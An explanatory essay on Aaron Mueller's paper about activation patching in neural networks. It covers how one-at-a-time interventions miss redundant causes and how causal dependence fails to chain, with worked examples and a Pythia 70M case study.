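# Aaron Mueller's "Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects": what interventions on neural networks fail to show

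## The paper and the method it examines

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), by Aaron Mueller, is a short paper about how researchers decide which parts of a neural network cause its behaviour. Mueller, a computer scientist now at Boston University, wrote it as a postdoctoral fellow and presented it in July 2024 at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the effort to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. Training produces these algorithms by setting millions or billions of numerical weights, which the network uses to calculate an output from an input. Researchers can read every number in this calculation and still not know which ones matter for a given behaviour, so they usually change one part of the network, run it again and look at the output.

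Mueller makes two claims about what such tests fail to show. First, changing one part at a time misses causes that have substitutes. If either of two parts is enough for the behaviour, removing one barely changes the output, and the test identifies neither as a cause. These are the "missed causes" of the title. Second, counterfactual dependence is not transitive. B may depend on A, and the output on B, while the output hardly depends on A. A diagram of causal links therefore leaves it unclear how its early parts affect the output, hence "ambiguous effects". Most of the paper is conceptual argument, built on examples that philosophers of causation have long discussed. Its one case study, in a trained language model, concerns the second claim. Mueller supports the first with reasoning and other groups' findings.

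### Activation patching

Both claims depend on describing the network as a causal graph, in which nodes represent variables and arrows represent the influence of one variable on another. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey from the same summer, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) describe the network's whole computation this way. The input is at one end, the output is at the other, and every component in between is a mediator, a variable through which a cause reaches its effect. A component is any part that a researcher can change on its own, such as a neuron, a learned feature or an attention head (a unit that moves information between words). Its activation is the value or set of values it has for a given input.

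The idea of a mediator comes from fields like medicine. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They explain it with the example of a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on their health, so part of the drug's effect runs through the aspirin. In a network, the prompt corresponds to the drug and a neuron to the aspirin.

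Mueller illustrates activation patching with grammatical agreement. A competent model gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The manager", and the reverse after "The managers". To test whether a neuron encodes the subject's number, the researcher runs the model on "The managers" and stores the neuron's activation. The researcher then runs the model on "The manager", replaces the neuron's activation with the stored one, and lets the rest of the network compute from there. If this shifts the model's prediction towards "are", the neuron affected the choice of verb.

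The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference here is the score of "is" minus the score of "are". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) prefers this measure to most alternatives because a component that raises both verbs' scores equally does not change it. The paper also points out that probabilities distort effects, since adding 2 to a logit can move a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model can bring the two scores closer together.

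The change in this yardstick is the component's indirect effect. Mueller and colleagues write it as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

where x is the input, m the yardstick, z the component, z₁ its ordinary activation on x and z₂ the substitute. The "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes. Suppose the ordinary run puts "is" 4 points above "are" and the patched run only 1 point above. The indirect effect is then 3. If the patched run also gives 4, it is zero.

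The substitute z₂ can also be zero or an average over many inputs, instead of an activation from another prompt. Researchers call all such replacements ablations. Setting a neuron to zero removes everything it carried, whereas using the activation from "The managers" changes only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using activations from another prompt for this reason, but warn that the results hold only for the prompts tested. They also distinguish two directions of replacement. Noising, the method described above, puts an activation from the altered input into the original run to test whether the original activation was necessary to keep the behaviour. Denoising puts an original activation into the altered run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two methods can give different results for the same component.

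In an example from Vig and colleagues, a language model gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio is 13.1. They measure the total effect of changing the word as the proportional change in this ratio, which is about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect of one neuron, they leave "nurse" in the prompt and give only that neuron the activation it has for "man". They found that a small share of components accounted for much of the effect, and that some components amplified one another, which implies that scores for single components need not add up to the effect of the group.

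Patching is still a standard tool. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes it in much the same terms and adds that a component whose effect is close to zero is not on a causal path between the altered input and the difference in output. Mueller's first claim rejects this inference, because a component can lie on such a path and still score zero if another component performs the same function.

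### From patches to circuits

Each patch yields one number about one component, so researchers run many patches to assemble a circuit, a subgraph of components and connections that is supposed to carry out a single task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the common workflow. Researchers choose a behaviour and a metric, decide how finely to divide the network, then patch repeatedly to remove whatever the behaviour does not need.

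Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the last step. It starts at the output and works backwards. At each connection it substitutes the activation from the altered prompt and measures how much further the model's predictions drift from those of the intact model. If the extra drift is below a threshold τ, which the researcher sets, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. One test task was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, ACDC kept 68 of some 32,000 connections for this task, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

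A connection whose effect falls just below the threshold τ is left out of the circuit, just like a connection with no effect. Mueller uses this to answer the objection that puzzles about all-or-nothing causes do not arise in networks, where effects come in degrees. Although the measured effects are graded, the threshold makes the published circuit all-or-nothing. The order of testing can also matter, because ACDC tests each connection in a graph from which it has already removed others. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed their results in one case.

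A circuit claim therefore depends on assumptions about what the patches leave out. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three for activation patching. The chosen components must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the metric must reflect the property of interest. They read ten interpretability papers, several of them well known, and found no section stating assumptions of this kind. They picked the ten by hand, so the count does not measure how common the omission is. The first two assumptions are close to Mueller's worry about substitutes, but Lin and Liu arrive at them through econometrics.

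### Lewis's definition and its rivals

The method rests on David Lewis's theory of causation. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) says that event E causally depends on event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and E would not have occurred had C not occurred. When both events happened, the first condition holds automatically, so only the second needs testing. An ablation tests it fairly directly by removing the component's normal activation and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

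In Lewis's 1973 paper, however, dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. C causes E if a chain of events leads from C to E, each depending on the one before. Lewis needed the chains partly to handle preemption, where a backup would have produced the effect if the actual cause had been absent. (The survey by Mueller and colleagues dates the chains to Lewis's work of 1986, but they already appear in the 1973 paper.) Lewis also writes that causation must be transitive, while dependence may not be. So the founding text already allows for both of Mueller's problems. Patching measures dependence, which can be absent where there is causation and can fail to hold between the two ends of a chain.

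After fifty years, philosophers still disagree about whether Lewis was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001, revised 2024) reports that the debate has cast doubt on any simple counterfactual analysis of causation in single cases. *Metaphysics of Causation*, a short survey for students, covers six families of theory and finds that none fully reduces causation to something else. Mueller considers four alternatives.

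Regularity theories hold that a cause is whatever the effect regularly follows. Mueller objects that this treats correlation as causation and would fill a circuit with false positives. Lewis similarly objected that such theories struggle to tell the real cause from a side effect of that cause.

Inferential theories, which Mueller traces to J. L. Mackie's 1965 work, explain causation through rules under which certain causes are always followed by a certain effect. Recent versions by Holger Andreas and Mario Günther address redundant causes and failures of transitivity, the two points at issue, so in principle they do better on both than Lewis's theory. Mueller sets them aside because evidence for such rules would be hard to distinguish from evidence of strong correlation. This seems the weakest of the four dismissals, because someone who can intervene freely on a network could also test a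 proposed rule by intervening.

A third approach, due to Wesley Salmon, identifies causation with the transfer of a conserved quantity, as when one billiard ball passes momentum to another. Mueller finds this appealing and sees a possible counterpart in recurrent networks, where components write to and erase from a state carried from word to word. Mueller leaves open what the quantity would be in the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The last approach counts C as a cause of E if including C shortens the shortest possible description of E. The objection is that a variable can describe an effect without producing it, so a component that merely mirrored the model's answer would count as a cause.

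Mueller keeps the counterfactual theory for a practical reason, arguing that many of its rivals draw their appeal from settings where counterfactuals are hard to obtain. In a clinical trial, for example, a patient receives one treatment, and nobody can observe what the other would have done to the same patient at the same time. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Vig and colleagues had already noted that it does not arise for a neural network, because the experimenter can run the same sentence under any intervention. This is a good argument that the counterfactual evidence is available, but it does not show that Lewis's theory identifies causes correctly from that evidence. Mueller does not claim that it does, only that counterfactual tests suffice if researchers interpret them correctly.

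### Two senses of "counterfactual"

The word "counterfactual" is ambiguous, which makes interventions harder to interpret correctly. Mueller calls an activation counterfactual if it would not arise naturally on the given input. This includes the activation of a neuron set to zero or to its value from another prompt, such as "The managers". Others use the word for the altered prompt.

In a later paper, *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Questions on the lowest rung are about whether two things go together. Those on the second are about what happens, on average over a set of prompts, when an experimenter changes something. Only those on the third are counterfactual, asking what the output of a particular observed run would have been if one thing had been different. They place activation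 patching on the second rung. To reach the third, they argue, a researcher must infer the hidden factors behind the observed run, make the change, and then work out the result with those factors held fixed, and patching only makes the change. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that about half used language that a reader could take as stronger than the method supports, typically by reporting a patching result as "the circuit" for a task. That figure is rough because language models did most of the coding and agreed only moderately on how strong each claim was.

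The verdict on patching looks too strict for the simplest case, a single forward pass up to the point where the model picks a word at random. Such a pass has no hidden factors, because the input and the weights fix every activation and the network's code specifies how each one depends on the others. A researcher can therefore compute exactly what the score of "is" would have been on this prompt with this neuron at that value. Patching cannot establish the larger claims that people often want, for instance that the model would have refused a request had it recognised the request as harmful, or that no other component could have produced the same result. Joshi and colleagues themselves list as an open question when patching and true counterfactual reasoning coincide.

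In the 2024 paper, then, "counterfactual intervention" mostly means "intervention". Both of Mueller's arguments still hold with the simpler term, because they concern what changing one component reveals, whether on one prompt or a thousand. The later paper does not withdraw them, and it cites the 2024 paper only in passing, when discussing ambiguous terminology.

Lewis restricted his analysis to particular events and set causal generalisations aside, and the stories Mueller borrows are also about single occasions. Patching scores usually are not, so the philosophical examples need to be applied to them with care. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on the statistics of claims based on interventions, treats the reported score as an average over a population of intervention tests. An average near zero could mean that the component has a substitute on every prompt, which is Mueller's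 missed cause. The component may instead matter a great deal on a few prompts and not at all on the rest, or push the output in opposite directions on different prompts. In those two cases, looking at the prompts one by one would be enough to find it.

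## The argument that redundant causes are missed

Mueller takes the main example for the first claim from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, the rocks arrive together, and the bottle shatters. If either of them had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle. The shattering therefore does not depend counterfactually on either throw, and a test based only on such dependence would count neither throw as a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that two or more causes act at once and each would have been enough alone.

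The example feels contrived because simultaneous redundant causes are rare in everyday life. Mueller expects them to be much more common in neural networks, where all the neurons in a layer act on the next layer at once and some of them probably have similar effects.

### Saturation

In Mueller's network version of the story, two neurons, A₁ and A₂, both raise the activation of a third, B. Either one alone brings B close to its maximum, so the two together raise it barely further. The paper gives no numbers, but a simple formula has the right shape:

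B = sigmoid(10(A₁ + A₂) − 5)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. Its curve is steep around zero and almost flat far from it.

| A₁ | A₂ | Number entering the sigmoid | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 0.9999997 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.9933 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.9933 |
| 0 | 0 | −5 | 0.0067 |

When both neurons are at 1, removing one lowers B by about 0.007, while removing both lowers it by about 0.99. Turning on one neuron when both are off raises B by about 0.99. A researcher who ablates neurons one at a time and keeps those with an effect above 0.05 would keep neither, although the two together account for nearly all of B's activation.

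Ablating either neuron has little effect because the curve flattens. The first neuron to be activated produces most of the increase in B, so the second adds almost nothing. Ablation always measures a neuron as if it had been activated last, because everything else is still in place. If the effects were additive, say B = 0.5A₁ + 0.5A₂, removing either neuron would lower B by 0.5 whether or not the other was active, and the test would find both. Mueller concedes that effects in networks will often be additive, and that as of 2024 nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The argument proves that one-at-a-time tests can miss causes, but not how often they do.

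In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, which Mueller co-wrote, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) give a general formula for the contrast. A component's noising effect equals its denoising effect plus an interaction term, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. If both neurons are 1 in the original run and 0 in the altered run, the denoising effect of A₁ is 0.9866 and the interaction is −0.9799, so the noising effect is 0.0067. They prove that the interaction is zero when the effects of the component and the rest of the model add. For a group of components, the joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more. For the two neurons, that gives 0.0067 + 0.0067 + 0.9799 = 0.9933.

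Whether a researcher misses a redundant cause also depends on where they measure its effect. Removing either neuron lowers the sigmoid's input from 15 to 5, a change that is easy to see. This is one reason to measure effects in logits, where Heimersheim and Nanda say most patching effects are additive. However, logits do not help if the saturation happens inside the network, between the component and the output.

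Researchers knew about this problem before they used patching on language models. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates it with a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output. The gradient, which measures the response to very small changes, is also zero. The paper's method, DeepLIFT, compares the actual state with a reference state, here both inputs at 0, and divides the whole difference in output between the inputs, which here get half each.

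### Preemption

Now suppose that Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle before Billy's rock, which is also on target, can hit it. This is preemption, in which one cause acts and keeps a backup from acting, and the backup takes over if the first cause is removed. Mueller gives the example of "backup heads" in language models, which are attention heads that become active when a researcher ablates others.

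In such cases, Mueller says, simple ablation would reveal the first cause, A₁, but not the backup, A₂, unless the researcher had already ablated A₁. Ablation does miss the backup, which is doing nothing that an ablation could remove, but it reveals A₁ only if the backup doesn't fully compensate for the loss. Suppose A₁ contributes 1 to the output, and the backup contributes c once A₁ is gone. Ablating A₁ then lowers the output by 1 − c. If c is 0.7, a figure Heimersheim and Nanda take from one study, the drop is 0.3, which is why they expect the first component to stay visible. If c is 1, the drop is zero and the test misses both components.

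The bottle story is a case of full compensation, since the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the same story to show that the "but-for" test, familiar from law, fails for Suzy's throw. Under this test, an event is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. Mueller's statement therefore holds for partial backups but not for complete ones, so the problem is somewhat worse than the paper suggests.

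*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice, a woman with bad credit, applies for a loan and is turned down. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and still refused the loan. If her credit had been good, the bank would have rejected her without checking it. Neither change alone alters the outcome, so by the but-for test, neither her gender nor her credit caused the rejection, even though the bank rejected her for being a woman.

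### Noising, denoising and logic gates

If ablation fails because the substitute is still present, each component can instead be tested with the substitute absent, as denoising does. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference between ablation and denoising with two logic gates. An AND gate is on only when both inputs are on, and an OR gate is on when at least one is. Both inputs are on in the original run and off in the altered run.

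| Gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | Output breaks: finds both A and B | Nothing changes: finds neither |
| A OR B | Nothing changes: finds neither | Output returns: finds both A and B |

(Their paragraph on the OR gate twice has "denoising" where the sense requires "noising".)

The AND row describes components that work in series or depend on each other. In an invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head alone leaves "Peace" missing. The OR row describes components that are each sufficient on their own, like the rocks that hit the bottle at the same time.

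Combining noising and denoising still misses some causes. Suppose an output is on when (A AND B) OR (C AND D). Noising A alone has no effect because C and D keep the output on, and denoising A alone has no effect because B is still off. The same holds for B, C and D by symmetry, so testing one component at a time misses all four. Detecting them requires changing components jointly, such as denoising A and B together.

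Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backups as OR gates, but denoising misses a backup that is dormant in the original run. Denoising copies a component's activation from the original run into the altered run, and copying the backup's inactive value restores nothing. If the backup fully compensates for the loss of the first cause, denoising finds the first cause but not the backup, and noising finds neither.

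### Mueller's remedies and what they cost

Mueller's first recommendation is to ablate a component where it is active, inject a high activation where it is not, and keep the component if ablation weakens the behaviour or injection produces it. This is broader than denoising because the injected value need not come from the original run, so it can switch on a backup that was dormant there. But injection shows what a component can do, which may differ from what it did on a given prompt. Billy's late rock, for example, would pass this test because it would break an intact bottle.

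The paper also recommends more varied data. Suppose one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both activate a neuron that predicts country names. On prompts full of both kinds of term, the two detectors look redundant. A prompt about rivers and mountains activates only the first detector, so ablating that detector should have a visible effect. Varied prompts can separate components that only partly overlap, but not exact duplicates, which are active on all the same inputs.

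Mueller thinks duplicates, and mixed cases like the four-component one above, may require some search over sets of components. The number of sets grows quickly. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which can be combined as follows.

| Heads changed together | Number of sets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 10,296 |
| 3 | 487,344 |
| 4 | 17,178,876 |
| Any number | about 2.2 × 10⁴³ |

Testing every pair of heads is feasible, but if three heads can each do the job alone, ablating pairs also shows no effect. Smaller components produce far more combinations. For example, 10,000 neurons form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full combinatorial or recursive search is guaranteed to account for all interactions, and that this is infeasible for the models people care about. Such a search is practical only for a small group chosen beforehand,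 such as ten neurons, which have 1,023 subsets to test. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes tests of every subset of particular neuron groups in pre-trained language models.

Mueller's compromise is greedy search, which builds up a set by repeatedly adding whichever component increases the effect most. Choosing ten of the 144 heads this way takes 1,395 tests. It might well succeed in the sigmoid example, because the initial effect of 0.007 is small but not zero, and once A₁ is removed, the effect of A₂ jumps to 0.99. With a perfect OR gate, the first step can't identify either input, because both score exactly the same as an irrelevant component. Mueller therefore also proposes building toy models with known overdetermination and preemption, which researchers could use to test which shortcuts work.

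### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation, meaning the causation of particular events, that handles both versions of the bottle story. It describes a situation with variables and with equations for how they affect one another. As Halpern sets it out, a fact caused an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The fact and the outcome both occurred.
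2. Changing the fact would have changed the outcome, possibly while certain other variables are held at fixed values.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. (Otherwise dropping a match and sneezing could count as the cause of a fire.)

The second condition is the main one, and the definition's three versions differ on which values it lets the other variables take. The 2001 and 2005 versions allow, within limits, values the variables did not actually have. If the rocks arrive together, one may suppose that Billy did not throw. Whether the bottle breaks then depends on Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause, and so is Billy's by the same reasoning. Halpern's 2015 version allows variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. Billy did throw, so one may not suppose otherwise. The cause is now the pair of throws, and each throw is "part of a cause". Halpern works this out for a forest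 fire started by a match and by lightning, and notes that the simplest model of the bottle has the same structure.

That simple model includes only the two throws and the bottle, so it cannot distinguish rocks that hit together from a case where Suzy's hits first. The earlier *Causes and Explanations*, by Halpern and Pearl, adds variables for whose rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit, and in fact it did not hit. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because the bottle does not depend on it whichever actual facts we hold fixed. All three versions agree on these verdicts.

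The same procedure works in a network. A researcher can ablate A₁ while holding the backup at its ordinary activation, so that the backup cannot take over. The drop in output is then the whole contribution of A₁, even if the backup would otherwise have compensated fully. The researcher must either know which component to freeze or try many. For simultaneous causes, the 2015 definition also requires searching for the smallest set of components that must change together.

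The search is even larger than the one over subsets, because each variable can be part of the proposed cause, frozen, or left free to respond. With 28 variables there are 3²⁸, or about 2.3 × 10¹³, ways to assign these roles. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, found all minimal causes in problems of this size within three minutes each, using proofs that ruled out or confirmed whole groups of assignments at once. Their variables are features of a network's input, though, not components inside it. With 144 attention heads there would be around 5 × 10⁶⁸ assignments.

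### Objections

Mueller expects some readers to answer that missing a few causes is acceptable when the search space is so large. The reply is that the missed causes may not be a random sample. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, one-at-a-time tests will systematically miss those kinds. The paper does not show that this happens, so the possibility still needs checking. How much a missed cause matters also depends on the purpose. A partial list of components may be enough for a rough account of how a model does a task. It is much less useful for removing a behaviour, because an undiscovered substitute can still produce it.

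The other objection is that effects in networks come in degrees. Lewis moved in this direction in 2000, when he redefined causation in terms of how a cause influences the way an effect occurs. Mueller replies that thresholds make circuits all-or-nothing, and that even a graded measure can be misleadingly small, as the sigmoid shows.

Thresholds can hide causes even when their effects are additive. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised network that adds up contributions into a score and answers according to the score's sign. Suppose two components each contribute −1, so the score is −2 and the answer is "no". Ablating either one leaves a score of −1, and the answer is still "no". If each component contributes +2 on another prompt, patching in one of those values gives −1 + 2 = +1, and the answer flips. Patching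 either component therefore changes the answer, while ablating either one does not. Measuring the score would reveal both components under either method.

A graded measure does better if it takes substitutes into account. Urbaniak and colleagues describe the "degree of responsibility" proposed by Hana Chockler and Halpern, which equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the candidate. When Suzy's and Billy's rocks arrive together, only Billy's throw has to change, so k is 1 and Suzy's responsibility is one half. The continuity of networks therefore does not solve the problem, since the indirect effect is also graded and still assigns a redundant cause almost nothing.

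The philosopher Cameron Yetman, in *Representation in large language models* (2025), accepts that a null result does not rule out a causal role, but thinks redundant causes can in principle be detected. Yetman imagines a house that burns down after a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike. Someone with a time machine could prevent each in turn, and if the house burned down both times, that would show its destruction was overdetermined. Researchers can do the equivalent with a model, because they can run it on the same input as often as they like.

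This is a good answer to anyone who thinks redundancy makes causes inside a network unknowable, but it makes the practical task sound easier than it is. If the house burns both when we prevent only the grease fire and when we prevent only the lightning, each may have been sufficient on its own, or an arsonist may have burned the house down without either. To tell these apart, we have to prevent both at once and see whether the house still burns. In a network with thousands of components, nobody knows beforehand which ones to remove together.

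## The argument that causal links do not chain, and the Pythia case study

Mueller's second claim is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive, so a path of arrows from input to output in a circuit does not show that the first component affects the last. The standard counterexample, again from Ned Hall, involves a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked only because of the boulder, and survived only because of ducking. But the hiker's survival did not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived if it had never moved.

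The two questions about survival assume different background conditions. We check whether ducking mattered by imagining the hiker standing upright with the boulder still coming. We check whether the boulder mattered by removing it, which removes both the danger and the reason to duck. The boulder endangers the hiker but also causes the hiker to duck, and these two effects on survival cancel.

In many chains, the first event does make a difference to the last. If a billiards player hits ball A into ball B, and B knocks ball C into a pocket, then C would have stayed on the table without the shot. *Causes and Explanations* reports that Hall explains the contrast by distinguishing two kinds of causation. Production, as when one ball sets another moving, is transitive, but dependence is not. Lewis would count the boulder as a cause of the hiker's survival, because he accepts any unbroken chain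 of dependences. For a researcher studying a network, the practical question is whether changing the first component would change the output. Whichever philosopher is right, the hiker would have survived without the boulder.

### The boulder in numbers

Suppose that B = A and C = B − A, and that A is 1 in the original run.

| Run | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B patched to 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
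| A patched to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patching A changes B by 1, and patching B changes C by 1. But patching A doesn't change C, because A raises C through B and directly lowers it by the same amount.

The problem remains when the cancellation is only partial. If C = B − 0.9A, patching B still changes C by 1, while patching A changes it by only 0.1. Mueller uses such cases to answer the objection that effects in networks are a matter of degree. A chain of two strong links can have a weak overall effect, and a circuit that includes only components above an effect threshold would then include B and leave out A.

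### When dependence does carry through

Mueller takes two sets of conditions for transitivity from Halpern's *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* (2016). In the first, a₁, b₁ and c₁ are the actual values of A, B and C, and a₂, b₂ and c₂ are alternatives:

1. With A at a₁, B is b₁.
2. With B at b₁, C is c₁.
3. With A at a₂, B is b₂.
4. With A at a₂ and B at b₂, C is c₂.
5. c₁ and c₂ are different.

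The boulder case violates the fifth condition. Without the boulder (a₂), the hiker stays upright (b₂) and still survives, so c₂ is the same as c₁.

Halpern proves that conditions of this kind are sufficient and necessary, given that each link holds. But they also nearly restate what we want to know. If setting A to a₂ already brings B to b₂, then forcing B to b₂ as well changes nothing, so the last three conditions together amount to the claim that changing A changes C. A researcher could test that directly, in one run, by patching A and looking at the output.

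The second set is more useful because it concerns the structure of the graph. It also assumes that B depends on A and C on B, and adds two requirements:

1. For every value that B can take, some value of A produces it.
2. B lies on every causal path from A to C.

Mueller calls a B that meets the second requirement a causal bottleneck. Halpern's example is a student whose grade determines which university accepts her, which in turn determines which city she moves to. Her grade affects where she lives only through the university, so the university is a bottleneck. The boulder example fails this requirement because the boulder prompts the hiker to duck but also threatens the hiker directly.

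A bottleneck alone does not guarantee that causal links chain, as another of Halpern's examples shows. Jim plans to set off a bomb by pressing a button with his right hand. A dog bites that hand, so he presses the button with his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused the left-handed press, and the press caused the explosion, but the bite did not cause the explosion. The button press is a bottleneck, but it has three possible values (left hand, right hand, no press), and the bite can only switch it between the first two.

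| Case | A can produce every value of B | B is on every path | C depends on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billiard balls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boulder | Yes | No | No |
| Dog bite | No | Yes | No |
| B = A, C = B + A | Yes | No | Yes |

Mueller overstates what a bottleneck guarantees. The paper says that one may assume dependence if the intermediate node is a bottleneck "and/or" if A can determine it, but Halpern's theorem requires both. The paper also suggests that chains would be transitive if B were the entire residual vector, the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its results. Suppose this vector holds two numbers, one set by A and the other by a different component, and the output uses only the second. Every path from A to the output passes through the vector, A changes the vector, and changing the vector can change the output, but A has no effect on the output.

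### Do neurons meet the conditions?

Mueller expects chains of neurons to fail both sets of conditions. For the first set, Mueller argues that no value of A alone is likely to fix the value of B, because many neurons influence B at once. This misreads Halpern, whose conditions apply within one fixed context, which for a network means a given prompt with given weights. Within that context, each value of A leads to exactly one value of B, however many other neurons contribute, so the only open question is whether C changes.

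The argument about the second set is better. If B is one of n neurons in the layer between A and C, it is on only one of the n paths from A to C through that layer. With 1,000 neurons per layer, two intermediate layers give a million paths and three give a billion. A single neuron, attention head or learned feature will therefore rarely be a bottleneck.

However, this second set of conditions is sufficient for transitivity, not necessary. Halpern points out that when A reaches C by several paths, their effects may cancel but need not, and in the last row of the table they add up. So when the conditions fail, we cannot infer from the individual links whether C depends on A. This is a weaker conclusion than Mueller's, which is that dependence in networks will generally not be transitive.

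As a rough calculation, suppose A affects C through 1,000 paths, one of which passes through B, and each path contributes +1 or −1 at random. The total would typically have a size of about √1,000, or 32. That is far less than the 1,000 we would get if all the contributions had the same sign, but far more than the contribution of size 1 through B. So A would usually affect C, but knowing the effect through B would tell us almost nothing about the size or direction of the total effect. Real networks are not random in this way, so we would have to measure them to find out how often strong links accompany a weak overall effect.

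### The succession feature in Pythia 70M

Mueller's one experiment uses Pythia 70M, a language model with six layers and 70 million parameters. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues, including Mueller, had built circuits for this model out of learned features instead of neurons. They obtained the features with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often tell what a feature responds to.

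Marks and colleagues automatically clustered prompts on which the model seemed to be doing the same thing. In cluster 382, the model continues numbered sequences, for instance by predicting "4" after a list with items 1, 2 and 3. The circuit for this cluster combines two mechanisms. General succession features promote the next item in a sequence, while narrower "induction" features recognise a repeated pattern in the text and copy from its earlier occurrence. One of the general succession features, in the attention part of layer 3, had no incoming edges, so the circuit showed that the feature mattered to the prediction but not how the model computed the feature.

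Mueller reran the method on the same prompts with a different target. The original target was the model's loss, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). The new target was the negative activation of the succession feature itself, number 14579 in its dictionary. Everything else stayed the same:

- To ablate a feature, the method sets it to zero. This is a reasonable baseline for sparse features, which are at zero on most inputs.
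- A feature enters the circuit if its estimated indirect effect on the target exceeds 0.4, and an edge if its effect exceeds 0.04.
- The effects are estimates, because running the model once for each of nearly 600,000 features would take too long. The method multiplies the change in a feature's activation by the gradient of the target, adding up gradients from several points between the original activation and zero.

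The new circuit contained features and edges missing from the old one. In one chain, layer 0 features detect specific numbers, layer 1 features detect sequences of numbers in any order, and layer 2 features detect increasing sequences. In another, layer 0 features respond to all commas, layer 1 features respond only to commas within lists of numbers, and layer 2 features respond to both the commas and the items in those lists. These features feed into the succession feature, partly through induction features that are active only in particular contexts.

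This is a clear example of a circuit leaving out how one of its own parts arises. It is weaker evidence for non-transitivity, because the missing features may have had small effects on the output without any cancellation. Suppose that ablating a number detector lowers the succession feature by 0.5, which passes the threshold of 0.4, and that lowering the succession feature by 1 raises the loss by 0.1. Ablating the detector then raises the loss by 0.05, which does not pass the threshold. The loss still depends on the detector through the succession feature, but the detector appears only in the circuit for the succession feature.

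The two thresholds of 0.4 aren't comparable, since one is in units of loss and the other in units of a feature's activation. The choice of prompts also makes the loss threshold hard to pass. Marks and colleagues kept only prompts on which the model was already confident, with a loss below 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the experiment. Lowering the correct token's logit by one point raises the loss by about 0.15 if it starts at 0.1, and by about 0.37 if it starts at 0.3. A component with that much influence on the logit would miss the threshold in both cases, because the same flattening that hides redundant causes occurs here at the model's output.

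The missing edges are ambiguous for a similar reason. Marks and colleagues score an edge by its effect on the output through the downstream feature, so a missing edge can mean that the effect was small at either step. A direct test, which Mueller does not report, would ablate the increasing-sequence detectors and record both the succession feature's activation and the probability of "4". If the activation dropped sharply but the probability barely changed, and ablating the succession feature itself changed the probability a lot, the structure of the boulder example would be a serious candidate explanation.

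The labels also call for some caution. Mueller assigned them by hand, after looking at the text on which each feature is active and the tokens whose logits change most when it is ablated. The paper concludes that feature 14579 responds mainly to numerical succession, but Marks and colleagues describe the layer 3 succession features as incrementing letters as well as numbers. Prompts full of numbered lists cannot show which description is right, because the upstream features they activate will mostly concern numbers either way, so lists of letters would be a better test.

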